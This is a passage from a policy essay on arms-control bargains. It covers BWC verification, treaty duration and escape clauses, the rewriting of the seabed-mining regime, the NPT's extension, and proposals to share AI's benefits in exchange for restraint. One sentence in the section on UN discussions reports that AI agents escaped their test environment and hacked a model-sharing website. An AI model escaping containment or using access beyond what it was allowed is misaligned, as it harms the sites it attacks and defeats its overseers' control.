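| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles after 1970: limits that needed little inspection | Warships: the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, which relied on intelligence instead of inspectors |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: a treaty with intrusive inspections | Space weapons after 1970: repeated talks and no agreement |

Rockets and spacecraft provide their best evidence, because both changed over time. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted inspections, which the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles stood in underground silos, and space rockets had grown larger and used separate launch sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

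Space technology developed in the opposite direction. Analysts could easily identify the early satellites, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 needed no inspectors. Later spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair it or wreck it, and armies and businesses came to rely on satellites. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a complete ban was impossible to verify and that inspections would reveal too much.

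Vaynman and Volpe group biology since 1953, when molecular biology took off, with modern space technology, and they expect such technologies to produce no agreements. They regard the BWC as an exception that supports their theory, because it has no means of verification. They judge that 23 of their 29 cases strongly support the theory, five are neutral, and one, modern biology, gives moderate support.

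Vaynman and Volpe's scores for chemistry are a problem for their theory. They rate chemistry exactly as they rate modern biology, with military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart, little use by armed forces and wide use throughout the economy. Yet they group chemistry with nuclear technology, where they expect inspections, because chemical weapons played only a small part in armed forces. By their own account, so did biological weapons. Identical ratings can't explain why the chemical weapons ban has inspectors and the biological weapons ban has none. The quantities involved and the trade rules explain the difference better. Vaynman and Volpe also count motor vehicles as strong support for their theory because no treaty limits them, although few governments can ever have wanted such a treaty.

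Their point about secrets still fits what happened in 2001. It also suggests that the BWC had a better chance of getting inspectors before biotechnology spread through the economy, when hardly anyone was asking for them.

### Why a more valuable industry made inspections less acceptable

The condition for staying in a treaty, s − w + (a − r)·b ≥ 0, helps explain why the BWC has been stable but hard to improve. The treaty-dependent benefit a is close to zero, because a country outside the BWC can still buy insulin and read published research. The restriction cost r is also close to zero, because the ban doesn't restrict honest companies and there are no inspections. Export controls don't count towards r, because a state that left the BWC would still face them, and probably stricter ones. With a and r both near zero, the civilian value b drops out of the condition, so biotechnology could grow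 a thousandfold without giving any member a reason to leave.

A protocol would have changed this by raising r. Suppose inspections would give a state extra security worth 1 but reduce the civilian value of its biotechnology, b, by 2 percent through lost secrets and disruption. The state accepts inspections at b = 10, where the loss is 0.2, but refuses them at b = 100, where the loss is 2. It breaks even at b = 50, so enough growth in its industry leads it to refuse. The 2 percent is invented, and nobody has measured the real figure, but any fixed percentage gives the same pattern. A state that had accepted the protocol when b was 10 would have had a reason to withdraw once b passed 50.

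Suppliers also give up more by promising to share as b grows. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoided part of this problem because its trade rules gave members benefits that outsiders lost. For a country with a large chemical industry, a was probably greater than r, so growth made membership more attractive.

### The cooperation mechanism in late 2026

In December 2022 the BWC's members set up a working group to strengthen the convention "in all its aspects", including verification and Article X. They also decided to create a mechanism for cooperation, which would be modest under the BWC Working Group's draft of October 2025. A steering group of 20 states would choose projects, such as training or laboratory equipment, and all members would approve the year's projects as a package. Contributions to the mechanism's fund would be voluntary. Recipients would ideally pay 10 percent of a project's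 cost, or 5 percent if they are among the least developed countries or small island states. The convention's secretariat would grow from four people to seven.

On verification, the draft would only set up another working group, which would send its proposals to the review conference after next, in about 2032. Recipients would therefore get some cooperation first, while the United States and others put off deciding on inspections.

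Even this has been hard to agree on, because the working group decides by consensus. Its December 2025 session ended without a final report, according to *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), a CBW Events bulletin by the analyst Richard Guthrie, who reports from the meetings. Delegates had been arguing over whether the fund should include compulsory contributions and when its advisory group should meet. One delegate complained to CBW Events in a corridor that time was being spent on the name of a meeting while people were dying of preventable diseases.

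CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of the text by August 2026. The remaining disputes were mostly old ones. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) names transfer controls as the most deeply contested. A small group led by India and Norway got agreement on one paragraph about trade restrictions by recalling what earlier review conferences had said, but part of the text stayed open. The United States opposed letting non-member donors pay into the fund, and the Netherlands replied that it was unlikely to contribute if the European Union could not. The United States also questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification. Iran and Russia had objected to other parts of the draft in recent sessions.

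UNODA has scheduled the working group's last session for 7 to 11 December 2026, and the review conference that will receive its report is due in 2027. If delegates can't agree on the whole text, none of them is bound by the paragraphs already settled. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the whole process might then implode. Some individual delegates have begun to wonder whether another forum might work better, and Guthrie thinks the Geneva Protocol of 1925 would be the obvious choice. The protocol has no equivalent of Article X to argue about, but it bans only the use of biological weapons, so states could make and stockpile them without breaking it.

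## How treaty terms are changed after a forecast fails

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have failed for thirty years to add inspections, but they have never had to rewrite the ban itself. Other treaties contained terms that made sense only if a forecast came true, and when it didn't, their members had to change the terms or accept them. The deep-seabed regime's members changed their terms before anyone had mined anything, but NPT members kept the text and changed what they did under it.

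### Why states limit the term of an agreement

A government that doesn't know how an agreement will turn out can refuse to sign, or it can sign for a limited time. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos explained the second choice in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), using a model in which two states know the total gain from an agreement but not how much each will get. The version reprinted in *International Law and International Relations* gives the example of a joint research venture that will earn $25 billion. The two states invest equally and each expects half of the gain, but neither knows whose industry will make better use of the technology. If one industry turns out after some years to be getting far more and the agreement has expired, the states can negotiate a new one in which the state that gained more also invests more. If the agreement is permanent, the disappointed state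 can only accept the imbalance or violate the agreement.

Renegotiation takes time and effort, so it makes sense only when the division of gains is very uncertain. In Koremenos's simulations, each state has an income of 20 without the agreement and expects to receive 4 of the 8 that the agreement adds. Renegotiating costs 0.5. She represents the governments' caution by measuring their satisfaction as the cube root of their income. In a simplified calculation with her numbers, if the division may go wrong by 4 in either direction, a state ends up with 28 or 20. It likes that gamble as much as a certain 23.8, only 0.2 below the expected 24, so it won't pay 0.5 to correct the division later. If the division may go wrong by 8, the state ends up with 32 or 16, which it likes as much as a certain 23.1. Correcting the division is then worth 0.9, and the states choose a short agreement followed by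 a new one.

States must also be able to tell what effect the agreement is having. National income rises and falls for many reasons, such as good or bad harvests, and if these swings are large, states learn little about the agreement from a few years' experience. Koremenos therefore predicts that states will tend towards agreements of limited duration when they are uncertain about the agreement itself, and towards permanent ones when unrelated swings in income are large.

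Her model is about how states divide a known gain, but the forecasts behind peaceful-use bargains were mostly wrong about the size of the gain. She notes that the model can allow for uncertainty about the size, which gives states another reason to limit how long an agreement lasts. If they learn it isn't worth having, they can decline to renew it.

Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, predicted that states would more often limit how long their agreements lasted when uncertainty was greater, when they were more cautious and when renegotiation was easier. She tested this on a random sample of agreements from the UN's treaty collection, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. One group of researchers studied the background to each agreement and judged what problems the states had faced. A separate group recorded the agreement's terms, so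 that judgments about the problems could not influence the record. An agreement counted as highly uncertain if outside events could greatly change who gained from it, or if nobody could be sure how it would work in practice.

The predictions held up well. In *The Continent of International Law*, a working paper, Koremenos (2009) found this kind of uncertainty in 66 percent of 145 agreements, from 43 percent of those on human rights to 80 percent of those on economics. The opening chapter of her later book, *(Re)discovering the continent*, reports that over 80 percent of economic agreements have an end date, compared with just over half of environmental ones.

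This is good evidence that states choose limited terms when they are uncertain, but it doesn't show that limited terms help. The researchers had to infer how uncertain governments had been, sometimes decades afterwards, and they studied only agreements that states had concluded. Their sample therefore can't include the cases in the model where cautious states are too uncertain to agree. *Design in Context* (2014) adds that theories of this kind leave out earlier agreements between the same states, whose success or failure should influence the terms of the next one.

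Koremenos's (2019) best example of a limited term that worked is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas to raise and steady the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African growers, whose harvests were expanding fast, wanted room to grow. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* argues that the dispute over shares could not have been settled if the agreement had been permanent. Governments could accept a division for a few years, and they changed it in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent under the 1962 agreement to 30.8 percent under the 1983 one.

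She considers the end of the quotas a success, because the problem that had led to them was solved. Many growers would disagree. Governments suspended the quotas in July 1989 when they couldn't agree on new ones, and the price of coffee fell by about half within months.

### Escape clauses and the price of flexibility

Renegotiation reopens an agreement for everyone, while an escape clause lets one country temporarily suspend an obligation without breaking the agreement. Almost all trade agreements have an escape clause. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner 2001) explains why, using a model of two governments that have promised to keep trade barriers low but can't foresee how hard their own industries will press for protection. In each period, a government can keep its promise, use the clause and accept a penalty, or abandon the agreement.

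How well an escape clause works depends on the size of the penalty for using it. If the penalty is trivial, governments use the clause whenever an industry complains, and the agreement achieves little. If it is too high, nobody uses the clause, and the first severe shock ends the agreement. A moderate penalty lets a government give way to its industry for a while and then return to compliance with its reputation intact.

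The history of world trade rules fits this account. Until 1995, a country that used the main escape clause had to compensate the exporters it harmed or accept retaliation. Governments used it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used rules against dumping, which carried no such penalty, over two thousand times from 1970. In the trade talks that ended in 1994, governments made the main clause easier to use by ruling out retaliation for the first three years.

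Arms-control treaties rarely have an escape clause that lets a party suspend its obligations temporarily. Rosendorff and Milner found none in the American–Soviet treaties on missile defences and medium-range missiles, though some arms treaties allow withdrawal. They infer that leaders face fewer sudden domestic pressures over weapons than over trade. That may be true, but a simpler reason is that the effects of suspending an arms treaty are harder to reverse. A government can raise a tariff for two years and then lower it with limited harm, while a state that built a bomb during a two-year suspension would still have the bomb afterwards.

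An escape clause for the promised benefits is much easier to include, and in effect the NPT has one. Under Article IV, states "in a position to do so" are to help, and each supplier judges its own position and faces no penalty for declining. Rosendorff and Milner's model implies that states will use an escape clause very often when there is no penalty, as reactor suppliers did.

Each time a treaty is reopened, members can make demands unrelated to the failed forecast, and one member can hold up a correction that everyone wants until it gets something else. Koremenos's model largely leaves this out, because it assumes that renegotiation restores the original expected division of gains. She acknowledges that the state that has gained most may also have become stronger, and will then bargain to keep some of its gains. Rosendorff and Milner think that renegotiating a whole agreement is by far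 the most burdensome way to make it flexible, and less likely to succeed than an escape clause.

Learning can also end an agreement. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) models two parties to an agreement that favours one of them, though neither knows which at first. Either party can leave at any time, and each does so once it is sufficiently convinced that the agreement favours the other. In the model, agreements can end too early or last too long, and vague terms make them last longer because the parties take more time to find out who is losing.

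### The forecasts for manganese nodules

Manganese nodules are lumps of ore, often the size of a potato, that lie on the ocean floor at depths of 4,000 to 6,000 metres. They contain nickel, copper and cobalt as well as manganese. In 1965 the American mining engineer John Mero estimated that the Pacific held about 1.5 trillion tonnes of them. He thought some of these metals were accumulating there faster than the world was consuming them.

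In November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, used Mero's figures to argue that the seabed should be the common heritage of mankind. He estimated that an international agency could have $5 billion a year to spend on poor countries by 1975, which was not far short of all official development aid at the time. (The sum included oil and gas from much of the continental shelf, which coastal states later kept for themselves.)

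Companies' activity seemed to confirm that mining was close. In 1974 the CIA raised part of a sunken Soviet submarine with a ship supposedly built to mine nodules for the businessman Howard Hughes, and the cover story probably made American mining look more advanced than it was. But real consortia were forming too, and in 1978 one brought up several hundred tonnes of nodules from a depth of about five kilometres.

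The countries that negotiated the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea between 1973 and 1982 expected to regulate a large industry. Countries that mined nickel, copper or cobalt on land wanted to limit competition from the seabed. Most developing countries wanted an international company, the Enterprise, to mine on everyone's behalf. They compromised on the parallel system, which required a company that wanted to mine to survey two sites. The new International Seabed Authority would give the company one site and reserve the other for the Enterprise or developing countries.

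The negotiators fixed many of the treaty's details in advance. To settle what miners should pay, they used a computer model, built by engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that calculated a mine's profits under different assumptions about costs and metal prices. The model helped delegates with opposed interests argue about the same numbers, but it also encouraged them to set precise rates for an industry that did not exist.

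| | Terms of 1982 | Terms of 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Production | a ceiling for 25 years, tied to growth in world nickel consumption | no ceiling, but world trade rules limit subsidies |
| Technology | companies must sell their mining technology to the Enterprise if it can't buy it on the open market | the Enterprise buys on the market or gets technology through joint ventures |
| The Enterprise | member states finance its first mine | members have no duty to finance it, and it starts with joint ventures |
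| Payments by miners | $1 million a year, then 5 percent of the metal's value, rising to 12 percent after ten years, or a smaller charge plus a share of profits | rates to be fixed later and to be similar to those for mining on land |
| Changing the system | a review conference 15 years after mining starts, which could eventually bind every member by a three-quarters majority | no such conference |

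The 1982 text thus included a way to correct its terms. But a review clause reassures only states that expect to have influence at the review, and this one frightened the countries whose companies would do the mining. A majority could change the terms after the companies had spent their money, and the United States objected that it might have to accept amendments its Senate had never approved.

### How the seabed terms were rewritten

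In April 1982 the conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, and West Germany and Britain abstained. President Reagan announced in July that the United States would not sign, mainly because of the mining terms. West Germany and Britain did not sign either, and most other industrial countries signed but did not ratify. Several of them passed their own mining laws, and in 1984 the United States issued exploration licences to four consortia.

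By then the business was collapsing. The world economy had slowed after the oil shocks, and new mines on land were producing plenty of nickel. The price of nickel fell from about $6,500 a tonne in 1980 to under $4,000 in 1986. Cobalt had jumped to about $25 a pound in 1979 after rebels invaded the mining region of Zaire, but it was below $6 in 1983. The consortia stopped spending on sea trials and waited.

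In 1990 the UN secretary-general, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, began informal talks on changing the terms. The convention would take effect a year after the sixtieth state ratified it, which gave the talks a rough deadline. The sixtieth ratification came in November 1993. Almost all of the sixty states were developing countries, and they might have to pay for a new international organisation by themselves, with no miners to regulate and nobody to finance the Enterprise.

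The amendment procedure of the Law of the Sea Convention was too slow to fix its seabed mining chapter in time. Negotiators instead wrote a separate agreement "relating to the implementation" of the chapter, but it replaced much of the chapter's text. To make this work, they provided that the new agreement prevails where the texts conflict, and that any state ratifying the convention after the agreement's adoption automatically accepts both. The General Assembly adopted the agreement in July 1994 by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. Germany, Japan, France, Britain, China and Russia joined the convention between 1994 and 1997.

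Developing countries gave up so much partly because the swing towards markets had made them more willing, and partly because the failed forecast meant they had little to lose at the time. Nobody was mining, so the production ceiling protected no one's exports for the time being, and the Enterprise had no staff or customers to defend it. If mines had opened in 1988, some governments would have been receiving money under the 1982 terms and would have fought to keep it. The industrial countries also had leverage because they were outside the treaty, and the old terms were worth very little without them. As Koremenos's caveat about bargaining power suggests, the talks shifted the balance of 1982 towards the states with the technology rather than restoring it.

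The new text postponed decisions on payments and on sharing the proceeds, as the Moon Agreement had done, but it assigned them to the Authority, which already had members, a budget and voting rules. The Authority has since issued about thirty exploration contracts. It hasn't settled how to divide the income, and no company has yet mined nodules commercially.

Under the 1994 agreement, if a state asks for the mining rules so that a company can apply for a contract, the Authority's council must try to complete them within two years. If it doesn't, it must still consider the application. Nauru, a small Pacific island state, used this clause in June 2021 on behalf of a subsidiary of a Canadian firm, The Metals Company. By then, demand for nickel and cobalt in electric-car batteries had led to new optimistic forecasts. The two years ended in July 2023 without a mining code, and members were still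 negotiating it in 2026. They disagree about royalties, environmental rules and whether to mine at all. About forty governments want a moratorium or a pause, because scientists know little about the animals that live on and around the nodules.

Forecasts have become less favourable again. Indonesia has greatly increased its nickel output and brought the price down, and many electric cars now have batteries that contain neither nickel nor cobalt.

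The United States, the largest country the rewriting was meant to attract, signed the 1994 agreement but stayed outside the convention because its Senate has never approved it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining licences under a 1980 American law. Within days The Metals Company applied for permission to mine in the Pacific. In January 2026 the government began letting companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together.

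The Authority's secretary-general and several governments, including China and France, object that nobody may mine the international seabed without the Authority's consent. The United States answers that the seabed rules don't bind a country that never accepted them. For a country with its own technology and capital, the treaty-dependent benefit a is small, while the burden of restrictions r, such as royalties, the reserved site and delay, is substantial. Such a country has more reason to stay outside the treaty as the expected value rises.

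### Why the NPT first had a limited term

Most of the states that wanted to limit the NPT's term were American allies. The American draft of 1965 and the Soviet draft of 1967 both provided for a permanent treaty. Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation* shows that the allies objected on security and industrial grounds. A West German official told the Americans in January 1967 that the treaty might stop German companies from keeping up with modern technology. Switzerland thought a permanent commitment hardly conceivable in a field that was changing so fast. Italy's delegate, Roberto Caracciolo, compared such a commitment to locking future generations in an iron corset, which might burst if they couldn't adjust it.

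Italy proposed that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) last a certain number of years and then renew automatically, except for states that gave six months' notice. The Soviet Union rejected this because it made leaving too easy. The two superpowers instead proposed a 25-year term, after which a majority of members would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Shaker suggests that they chose 25 years because the nuclear age was then about that old. West Germany had wanted five to ten years, and Tanzania complained that developing countries would remain technologically backward for 25 years. According to Onderco, who cites Koremenos, about half of security treaties have limited terms, which average five years, so the NPT's term was unusually long.

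Koremenos's 2001 article presents the NPT as a case that fits her model, and the objections from Bonn and Rome support her. These governments didn't know how the treaty would affect their industries and wanted to find out before committing themselves for good. But the solution differs from the one in her model in an important way, because the clause let members decide in 1995 how long the treaty would last but did not let them change what it promised. They could still threaten to let it lapse and use that threat to obtain promises elsewhere.

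### What members got for making the treaty permanent

By 1995 the European allies no longer objected. They had American protection, their industries had not suffered much, and opinion in several countries had turned against nuclear weapons. Resistance now came from the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries, many of which thought the nuclear powers had done too little to disarm. Some members wanted to extend the treaty for fixed periods, so that the question would come up again. They discussed whether, after each period, the treaty should continue unless a majority voted to end it, or end unless a majority voted to continue it. Others wanted to make an extension conditional on progress towards disarmament.

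The United States and its allies had a majority for indefinite extension, and more than a hundred countries sponsored a Canadian proposal for it. A narrow vote would have damaged the treaty, however, so they sought a package that nobody would oppose. The conference adopted it without a vote in May 1995. Besides the permanent term, it included:

- a stronger review process, with a conference every five years and preparatory meetings in the years before it
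- a set of principles and objectives, which called for a complete test ban by 1996, negotiations on ending the production of bomb material, and systematic efforts to reduce nuclear arsenals
- a call for preferential treatment of the treaty's non-nuclear members in peaceful uses, and for suppliers to require inspections of all of a customer's nuclear activities
- a resolution in favour of a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, which Arab states had insisted on.

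Members have kept these promises unevenly. Governments finished negotiating the test ban on time, but it still isn't in force, and negotiations on bomb material have never got going. The Middle East still has no such zone. The suppliers' 2008 exemption for India set aside the principle on inspections. None of these promises was a condition of the extension, so a disappointed government couldn't reopen the treaty's term. It could still withdraw, but for most states that would be a much more dangerous protest than voting for a shorter term.

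### Why the treaty's text stays the same

Article VIII of the NPT makes amendment almost impossible, and nobody has ever amended the treaty. A change needs the votes of a majority of all members, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every member on the IAEA's 35-seat Board of Governors. It takes effect only after a majority, including all of those governments, has ratified it, and then only for the members that ratify. Any one of more than thirty governments can therefore block a change.

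Members and suppliers have adjusted the Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain without needing a vote on its text. In 2000 members reinterpreted Article V, on peaceful explosions. After inspectors found in 1991 that Iraq had hidden much of its weapons programme, the IAEA wrote a new agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gives inspectors wider access. States can choose whether to accept it, and most have. Exporting countries tightened their rules among themselves, and isotopes and training replaced reactors as the usual form of help under Article IV. Because no vote was needed, exporters could change the terms of supply without their customers' agreement.

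Members discuss such changes together at review conferences, which work by consensus. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes the latest one, which diplomats from 130 states attended in New York. After four weeks its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, announced on 22 May that members could not agree even on an eight-page document. He said a very important reason was a paragraph stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". According to diplomats there, the United States insisted that the document criticise Iran. Iran refused, and objected that the document no longer included an earlier passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites.

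The 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without a document, which had never happened before, according to SWP (2026), a German research institute. The United States had blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone, and Russia did so in 2022 over references to the Ukrainian nuclear power station it was occupying. Viet called the 2026 result disastrous. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) says he thinks review conferences should not concentrate on regional issues, since a regional dispute has prevented agreement at each of the last three.

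The failure changed no one's legal duties, but it left questions about peaceful uses unanswered. Members did not agree on what to say about attacks on nuclear sites under IAEA inspection, although a state that accepts inspectors might reasonably expect some protection in return. They also have no common position on how far a country that has broken its safeguards obligations keeps its right to make fuel. The last commitments on peaceful uses that all members endorsed date from 2010. *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 conference* (Khotcholava, 2026) still lists peaceful uses among the areas of disagreement, alongside disarmament and the spread of weapons.

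There have been too few review conferences to tell whether the treaty's permanent extension in 1995 made agreement harder by removing governments' fear that the treaty would lapse. Two of the four conferences before 1995 failed to agree on a document, as did four of the six since. The wars in Ukraine and the Middle East would have been hard to deal with whatever the treaty's term. None of the last three conferences broke down over the number of reactors or the amount of technical help that members had received.

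### Why one regime rewrote its terms and the other did not

The 1982 seabed terms were precise, so everyone could see that they no longer fitted. A production ceiling linked to nickel consumption and a duty to finance a mine make no sense without a mining industry. Article IV of the NPT is so vague that the slump in reactor orders did not contradict it. This is roughly what Bowen and colleagues' model predicts about vague terms. Members stayed in the treaty partly because they could not show who had lost, but the same vagueness meant that a developing country with a grievance could not point to a broken promise.

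The two groups also had different leverage. The industrial countries were outside the seabed convention and could offer to join in exchange for better terms. By 1995 almost every state that mattered to the NPT, apart from India, Israel and Pakistan, was already a member, so members who wanted more from it could only threaten to make its future less certain. They used that threat once and obtained promises that were not legally binding.

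A full renegotiation of the NPT would also have put much more at risk. Its ban on new nuclear weapons was working reasonably well, and a government that proposed a firmer duty to supply reactors would have invited others to propose limits on enrichment or a date for disarmament. The seabed negotiators had no comparable ban to protect and could discard most of the detailed terms without making any country less safe, so their success is a weak guide to rewriting a treaty that also limits a weapon.

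## Forecasts of AI's civilian value and what sharing proposals assume

The seabed regime's members had to rewrite terms that a failed forecast had made useless. There are no such terms for artificial intelligence (AI) yet, because no treaty requires states to give up an AI capability in return for AI's civilian benefits. But researchers have drafted several such bargains, and governments have begun to offer some of the benefits while asking for little or nothing in return. All these schemes depend on a guess about what AI will be worth, and most also depend on a guess about how much of that value a country could get without joining.

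### Resources, access and proceeds

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, describe three ways to share the benefits of AI. Countries could receive the resources to build AI, access to systems that others have built, or a share of the money AI generates.

The resources include computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of how to train models. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in a shorter article with the same title, suggest that governments could pool computing power much as European countries pool money for the physics laboratory CERN. Sharing resources appeals most to governments that want their own AI industry and fear depending on foreign suppliers. It assumes that AI will be worth building locally and that most countries won't be able to afford enough computing power by themselves. It also requires providing several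 resources at once, because data are of little use without chips to process them, and about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access.

Sharing access is simpler. Companies could charge less in poorer countries, and governments could lend foreign customers money to buy AI products from companies in the lending country. Sharing access in these ways assumes that people in poorer countries would otherwise get AI late or be unable to afford it.

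Sharing money gives recipients the most freedom but depends on the boldest forecast of AI's value. Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise to give away part of their profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of the world's output. Even 1 percent of world output is more than $1 trillion a year. The clause would have paid nothing so far. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026).

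Companies may also abandon such promises as profits become likely. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to a non-profit, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. Governments could instead tax AI profits and raise foreign aid, though only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's aid target in 2023. A public fund could also buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends abroad.

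None of these routes requires restraint. Dennis and colleagues suggest that suppliers could make sharing conditional on joining safety agreements. Cloud companies could also check that nobody uses shared computing power to train a high-risk model. Sharing the money might encourage restraint more directly, because a country that expects part of the winner's gains has less reason to cut corners on safety to catch up. Sharing the technology could do the opposite, by bringing a lagging country close enough to the leader to make racing worthwhile.

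### Bargains that ask for restraint

The best-known proposal, *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024), takes its name and much of its structure from Atoms for Peace. Under it, the United States and its allies would lead a group of states with three commitments. Members would regulate their frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, to prevent catastrophes such as engineered pandemics. Members that stood to gain most would share the benefits, especially with members in the Global South. All members would keep advanced chips and large-scale cloud computing from non-members. Sharing would compensate members for the burden of regulation, and a member that broke the rules would risk losing its chips.

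In the formula for staying in a treaty, s − w + (a − r)·b, the ban on supplying outsiders is meant to make a, the treaty-dependent benefit, large. O'Keefe would keep r, the loss from restrictions, small by regulating only models with dangerous capabilities. The plan then depends on forecasts like the two Eisenhower made in 1953, that AI will become very valuable fairly soon and that chips will stay scarce enough that nobody can do without the suppliers.

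O'Keefe acknowledges several weaknesses. AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, so withholding them does more unintended harm. Some people in the Global South think that sharing programmes like the IAEA's have fallen short of their aims, and China may offer technology with fewer conditions. A recipient could also leave the agreement and keep the chips or models it had received.

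Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also uses chips as the incentive. An international agency would certify each country's AI regulation, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, published at Oxford, combine redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. They define benefit sharing as taking place "under conditions of safety", which makes the restraint part of the definition. The most demanding plan is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence, AI that surpasses people at everything, until 2040. In the meantime, all AI research becomes public and dozens of companies worldwide catch up with the leaders.

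| Proposal | Restraint asked | Forecast it needs |
|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | safety rules for frontier AI, and no chips for outsiders | AI is worth more than the rules cost, and outsiders can't make good chips |
| Belfield | certified regulation | countries will need imported chips for a long time |
| Adan and colleagues | keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading | AI's gains are large, and most would bypass poorer countries |
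| AI Futures Project | no superintelligence until 2040 | superintelligence is otherwise near, and would be dangerous enough to justify the wait |

The last plan depends less on civilian value than the others do. The argument for it relies mainly on s, the security each state gains from the others' restraint, as Frank Aiken's argument for a nuclear treaty did in 1958. If the danger proves smaller than the plan assumes, countries will have delayed much civilian value for little in return.

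### What governments had offered by late 2026

American policy came closest to a bargain in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration published its AI diffusion rule. As Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains, the rule sorted countries into three groups and let only close allies buy advanced chips almost freely. A government in the middle group could double its country's allowance by aligning its export controls and security rules with American ones. The rule assumed that these countries would want American chips enough to accept the conditions. That assumption was never tested, because the Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, days before it was due to take effect. That July, President Trump ordered officials to promote exports of American AI packages, a policy that treats access more as a sale than as a reward for restraint.

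China has chosen an international organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. Xinhua describes its aim as making AI beneficial, safe and fair, and mentions no limit on what members may build. President Xi Jinping also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If 130 countries shared them equally, each would get about eight places a year. In a speech reported by Caixin Global (2026), Cambodia's prime minister asked for broader access to advanced models and computing power, which would cost more.

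The wider declarations require even less. A February 2026 summit in New Delhi produced a text that 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed (The National, 2026). It lists "democratising AI resources" among its seven themes. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the text contains only voluntary initiatives and no concrete commitments.

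In July the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, which Brookings describes as the first international AI forum to include all 193 member states. Before the meeting, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed an AI Capacity and Access Framework as one of six outcomes and called for linking governance to fair access. By July, over 20 countries had joined a separate UN effort to build AI skills.

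Governments have mostly discussed AI's dangers elsewhere. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) recounts that, the same month, UN scientists described how AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The American representative told the Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States and China have also made a narrow deal on AI incidents.

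The offers of help and the talks on limits run separately, and a country gives up almost nothing by accepting help. As with early membership of the IAEA, a failed forecast is therefore unlikely to make recipients leave. Suppliers also get no restraint from recipients in return for their money, which may be why the sums are small.

### How much AI will be worth

Economists' estimates of AI's effect over ten years differ by more than a factor of ten, and much of the gap comes from using different numbers in similar calculations. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025) estimated that within a decade AI would profitably affect about 4.6 percent of the work done in the American economy and cut the cost of that work by 14.4 percent on average. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.66 percent for the whole decade. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group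 at the University of Pennsylvania, forecast in September 2025 that AI would make the American economy 1.5 percent larger by 2035.

Anthropic's estimate in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) is much higher. Its researchers took 100,000 conversations with its model, Claude, and had the model estimate how long each task would have taken without help. They calculated that if everyone adopted the AI of that time over ten years, American labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percent a year, or nearly 20 percent in total. The company has an interest in a high figure, and the calculation leaves out the time people spend checking the results. Acemoglu's inputs have the opposite weakness, because they come from early studies of much less capable models. For a country with a $100 billion economy, Acemoglu's estimate implies a gain of less than $1 billion a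 year, while Anthropic's implies almost $20 billion.

Both figures are for the United States, which is likely to supply AI under any sharing agreement. Recipients may gain less. *The Global Impact of AI: Mind the Gap* (2025), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, estimated that AI could boost growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. Some countries could even end up worse off. Dennis and colleagues warn that automation could erode poorer countries' advantage in work that needs a lot of cheap labour. A country harmed in this way would want compensation, and its claim would grow as AI became more successful.

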